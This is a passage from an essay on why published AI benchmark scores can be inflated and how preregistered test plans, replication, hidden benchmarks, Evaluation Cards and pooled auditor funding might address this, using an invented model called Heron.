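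The study shows how a registration can leave researchers almost as free to choose their outcomes as they were before. About a third of the estimates in registered papers concerned outcomes that the registration did not mention. Some registrations named only "health outcomes", which could cover dozens of measures. An AI developer that registered a plan to test "coding ability" would have the same freedom.

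Registered reports are stricter than ordinary preregistration. A journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before the study has any results, so the researcher has much less to gain from a positive one. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 standard papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues think less selective reporting is a plausible reason. Researchers may also use the format for hypotheses they already doubt, which would lower the figure even if reporting were no more honest.

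In AI, the closest equivalent would be for an outside tester to accept a model and agree with its developer, before testing it, to publish the score whatever it is.

### What replication projects found

The SCORE project, which grew to 865 researchers (The New York Times, 2026), tried to replicate findings from across the social sciences. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports the results for 274 positive claims from 164 papers. Most of the new studies were large enough to detect an effect of the original size almost every time. The replications produced a statistically significant result in the same direction for 151 claims (55%), and the median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies.

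The team tried 13 definitions of success, which gave success rates from 29% to 75%. It tested only positive claims, and some of those will have been positive by luck, so one would expect some decline even if every original researcher had been scrupulous.

Retesting only the models with the highest published scores can reveal a reporting gap even when no developer did anything wrong. Suppose 100 models would all average 70% on a benchmark over many runs, and each developer runs it once with a standard error of three points. The ten highest published scores will average about 75%, but an outsider who retests those ten models will get an average of about 70%. Retesters should therefore pick models at random, or at least before they see the scores.

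Replication can also be harder than expected. A cancer biology project planned to repeat experiments from 29 influential papers but completed the planned work for only 18, partly because of mundane technical problems, according to *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project*. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) describes the results from 23 papers, including some for which the team finished only part of the planned work. The New York Times reports that fewer than half of the findings held up.

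Kane and Kimmelman point out in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?* (2021) that the project did not establish how often early research wrongly dismisses treatments that work. Retests of impressive AI scores similarly can't show how often developers understate what their models can do, which is the main worry with hazard tests.

### A test plan for a model launch

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, is a step-by-step protocol for preregistering AI evaluations. The evaluator sets out the purpose of the test, designs it, and files a time-stamped plan before collecting the data. The evaluator may depart from the plan but must explain every change in the final report.

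The developer of Heron, the invented model, might file a plan like this one a week before testing begins.

| Item | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Model | The version customers will get, with its safeguards on, identified by a code computed from the model's files |
| Benchmarks | All 500 programming tasks in a public set, all 198 GPQA Diamond questions, and 400 dangerous requests |
| Harness | A fixed copy of the test software, with its prompts, tools and a limit of 200 steps per task |
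| Runs | Five per benchmark at the highest effort setting; the score is the average |
| Problems | Retry a failed connection three times; count cheating as failure |
| Publication | Every score on launch day, with any change to the plan marked |

Suppose the five runs of the programming benchmark give 74%, 77%, 78%, 79% and 82%. Without a plan, the developer could publish 82% and accurately call it Heron's best result, but the plan requires it to publish the average, 78%. If Heron also complies with 12% of the dangerous requests, up from 8% for its predecessor, the developer has to report that too, or readers will notice that it is missing. The developer could still try a better harness afterwards and publish 84%, as long as it labels the result as unplanned.

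A preregistered plan would also help show when a change of method is harmless. For example, Anthropic averaged Claude Opus 4.6's score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified over 25 trials, and Opus 4.7's over five. There may be an ordinary practical reason for the change, but outsiders can't tell whether the company chose these numbers before or after it saw the scores.

### What a filed plan cannot prevent

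The plan covers how the developer tests the model, but the developer may already have trained the model on the test. If Heron has memorised the 500 programming tasks, the scores from all five planned runs will be inflated, and only testing it on new tasks can reveal this.

Developers can also run tests before they preregister an evaluation. A drug company has no trial data when it registers a trial, but an AI developer has the model on its own computers throughout training. Preregistration solves part of this problem. Suppose a developer tries ten harnesses that all have a true score of 60%, with a standard deviation of two points between runs. The best of the ten scores will average about 63%. If the developer then preregisters the harness with the best score and runs the test again, the new score will average 60%, which removes the gain from luck. But if one harness raises the true score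 to 66% because it suits this benchmark, that gain will remain, and readers won't know that the developer tried nine others.

A dishonest developer might file the plan after getting a good result, then publish that score without doing new runs. An outside tester could prevent this by drawing the questions at random after the developer has filed its plan.

Carro and colleagues allow evaluators to keep a plan private, which makes sense for tests on dangerous subjects but creates another weak point. A developer could file ten private plans and reveal only the one that matched its results. A register would at least have to show how many plans each developer had filed.

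Developers can leave tests out of a preregistered plan if they expect poor results. A regulator or a large customer could require a minimum set of benchmarks.

Voluntary registration would also complicate any comparison of business models. If enterprise customers demanded registered plans, enterprise sellers would register more often. If those sellers then showed smaller gaps, the cause could be registration, their source of income, or the careful habits of the companies that agreed to register.

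### Preregistered AI tests so far

No major developer appears to have published a full plan of this kind before a launch. Carro and colleagues illustrate their protocol with one hypothetical study and five existing ones that they fitted to it afterwards, so there is no evidence yet that the protocol reduces inflation. They note that the UK AI Security Institute has reported using preregistration. NIST also used tests it had committed to in advance when it compared DeepSeek's V4 with US models.

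Researchers who study AI have preregistered some of their work. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, had a registered plan and lists its departures from that plan. The paper states that the plan was time-stamped before the manuscript went online, which is a weaker guarantee than filing a plan before collecting any data.

The most informative test of the idea is *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026). It addresses the problem of researchers who use a language model as a measuring instrument and adjust the prompt until they get the result they want. The paper proposes that researchers preregister the whole procedure, then run it on the next suitable model a company releases. They can't have tuned the prompt to a model that wasn't yet available.

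Thomas and colleagues used two tasks for which they knew the correct answer. In the first, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. These predated public chatbots, so every "yes" was presumably wrong. In the second, models compared what people had eaten on two consecutive days and said which day had fewer calories, though overall neither did. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on each model, and counted a combination as manipulated if it shifted the result at least three percentage points in the chosen direction.

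Across 20 models, about 73% of the successful manipulations failed on the next model. Thomas and colleagues had filed their own plan on 25 March 2026. On Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released after that, six of seven manipulations failed.

With only seven cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to almost 100%. Chance may also explain part of the result on the food task. With 100 pairs of days, a model that guessed at random would cross the three-point threshold about 31% of the time. The next model, also guessing, would fail to cross it 69% of the time, close to the 72.7% that Thomas and colleagues found. Filtering out lucky results is still useful, but it is weaker evidence about prompts that reliably slant the answer.

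A developer can't use this protocol for its own launch, because it has the next model long before the public does, but an outside tester could use it by filing its questions and harness before the developer releases the model.

### What an outsider needs to repeat a test

To repeat a developer's test, an outsider needs the same model. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) points out that companies can silently redirect a model's public name to a newer version. Two testers who use the same name six months apart may therefore be testing different models. Developers could solve this by keeping the exact version they tested available for a year or so. For a model like the o3 preview, which never went on sale, they would have to give testers special access.

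An outsider replicating an evaluation also needs the harness used in the original. Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored 12 well-known benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how much they disclosed about their evaluation setup. The four papers on simple question-and-answer or coding tests averaged 0.66, while the eight on agentic tests averaged 0.38. None of the eight fully identified the agent's software environment. One person did all the scoring, and some of the rules were judgment calls, but the result fits other evidence that agentic tests are the hardest to repeat.

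None of the eight papers reported what the evaluation cost, either. According to Moghadasi and Ghaderi, running a large agentic benchmark in full costs thousands of dollars per model, so researchers sometimes test only a subset of the tasks without disclosing it. If one run costs $3,000, retesting 20 models five times on each of ten such benchmarks would cost $3 million. A large developer could easily afford that, but most university groups could not.

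Outside testers need good methods as well as money. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) gives advice on every stage of an evaluation, and Carro and colleagues note that it recommends preregistration as the gold standard. Government institutes have also begun to publish guidance. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, focuses on running existing automated tests, which new outside evaluators will probably try first. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to publish enough for readers to understand a result and use it responsibly.

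### Hidden questions and the people who own them

Rerunning a public benchmark can't expose contamination, so some testers keep their questions secret. Outsiders then have to trust whoever holds the questions, which is a problem replication is meant to solve.

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, warn that a company that owns a private benchmark may also sell access to it or advise the developers it ranks, and could then shape the test, perhaps subtly, to suit those clients. Scale AI, for example, runs leaderboards with secret questions and sells training data to AI developers, and Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025. These ties don't show that Scale AI favors anyone, but readers can't check its scores because the questions are secret.

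Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the questions and answers private while publishing the test's design, including what it measures and the evidence that it does so. Their model is the SAT, an American college admission test whose owner keeps the current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. NIST's testing of face recognition software partly follows this approach. NIST, a public body with no product to sell, runs every company's software on the same hidden images and publishes detailed reports, but outsiders can see little of how it specifies the tasks.

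Testers who use a closed model through the company's servers have to send the company every secret question, and the company could store them. With an open-weight model, testers can run the test on their own computers. A hidden test may therefore lose its value faster for closed models, which would bias a comparison of open and closed developers. Testers can ask the company to agree not to store the questions, or replace some of them each year.

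### Evaluation Cards

Even without new tests, readers could learn more from existing scores if they knew which ones an outsider had checked. Reuel and colleagues designed Evaluation Cards to show this. Each card combines a description of the benchmark with the scores that different organisations have reported, and carries four kinds of warning or label.

- Whether the record includes the settings that an outsider needs to rerun the test
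- How much of the benchmark's basic documentation exists
- Whether the score comes from the developer, an outsider or both
- Whether scores for the same model differ by more than 5% between organisations or set-ups

Researchers can see the missing settings in detail, while other readers get a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." That warning would apply to most of the database, since about 96.5% of the results lack at least one basic setting. The typical benchmark has 10.7% of the documentation that a full card calls for. The space for a link to a preregistered plan was empty for all 635 benchmarks, although some evaluators may have registered a plan without anyone adding the link.

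The cards would flag the gap between Heron's developer-reported 80% and independent 74%, but they would miss a gap of one or two points, even if every score from that developer was too high by that amount. They also don't account for chance. If two honest testers made independent errors, each with a standard error of 2.5 points, their scores would differ by more than five points about 16% of the time. The label for who ran a test depends on what the evaluators declare, so it would not reveal a hidden payment.

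Reuel and colleagues deliberately give no grades and impose no penalties. A developer that reports nothing but its score gets a card full of warnings, which will affect its behaviour only if customers or journalists look at the card.

### Who chooses and pays the auditors

Outside audits of AI developers so far mainly concern safety. In the European Union, a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show they comply with the AI Act. Meta declined to sign it. Carro and colleagues note that signatories must carry out state-of-the-art evaluations of the most serious risks. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators to test the riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer appoints the evaluator and would normally pay it.

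Developers also arrange some safety evaluations with outside organisations such as METR and Apollo, sometimes without paying them. Anthropic did not pay METR to assess Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, but METR still depended on the company for access and information.

The developer picks its own auditor under both arrangements, as polluting plants did under Gujarat's usual system. This may matter less in AI if a few well-known auditors have reputations to protect, or more if there are so few clients that losing one would ruin an auditor. Neither arrangement is designed to check the capability scores on a launch page.

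With pooled funding, developers would no longer choose or directly pay their auditors. Developers, governments and donors would pay into a common fund, and an independent board with no developer seats would assign an auditor to each model. The $3 million programme of retests would cost six large developers $500,000 each, so affordability is not the main obstacle.

If contributions to the fund are voluntary, a company that dislikes its results can threaten the fund's income by refusing to pay. With six equal contributors, the fund would lose a sixth of its budget. If companies paid in proportion to their revenue, one of them might supply half the budget, and the board would know this when it decided how to publish that company's results. A compulsory fee would remove the threat, but it would require a law.

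A pool also leaves the auditors dependent on the industry as a whole. They would have no reason to favor one developer over another, but they might be lenient with all of them, especially if they hoped to work for a developer later. Public money and donations would reduce this dependence. Developers would still control access to their models, so even a well-funded auditor could get only ten days with a limited version.

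The Gujarat experiment tested central payment only together with other changes. Surprise rechecks would be the easiest of these to add to an AI fund. Having a second team repeat a random fifth of the retests would cost another $600,000 and would catch careless auditors as well as lenient ones.
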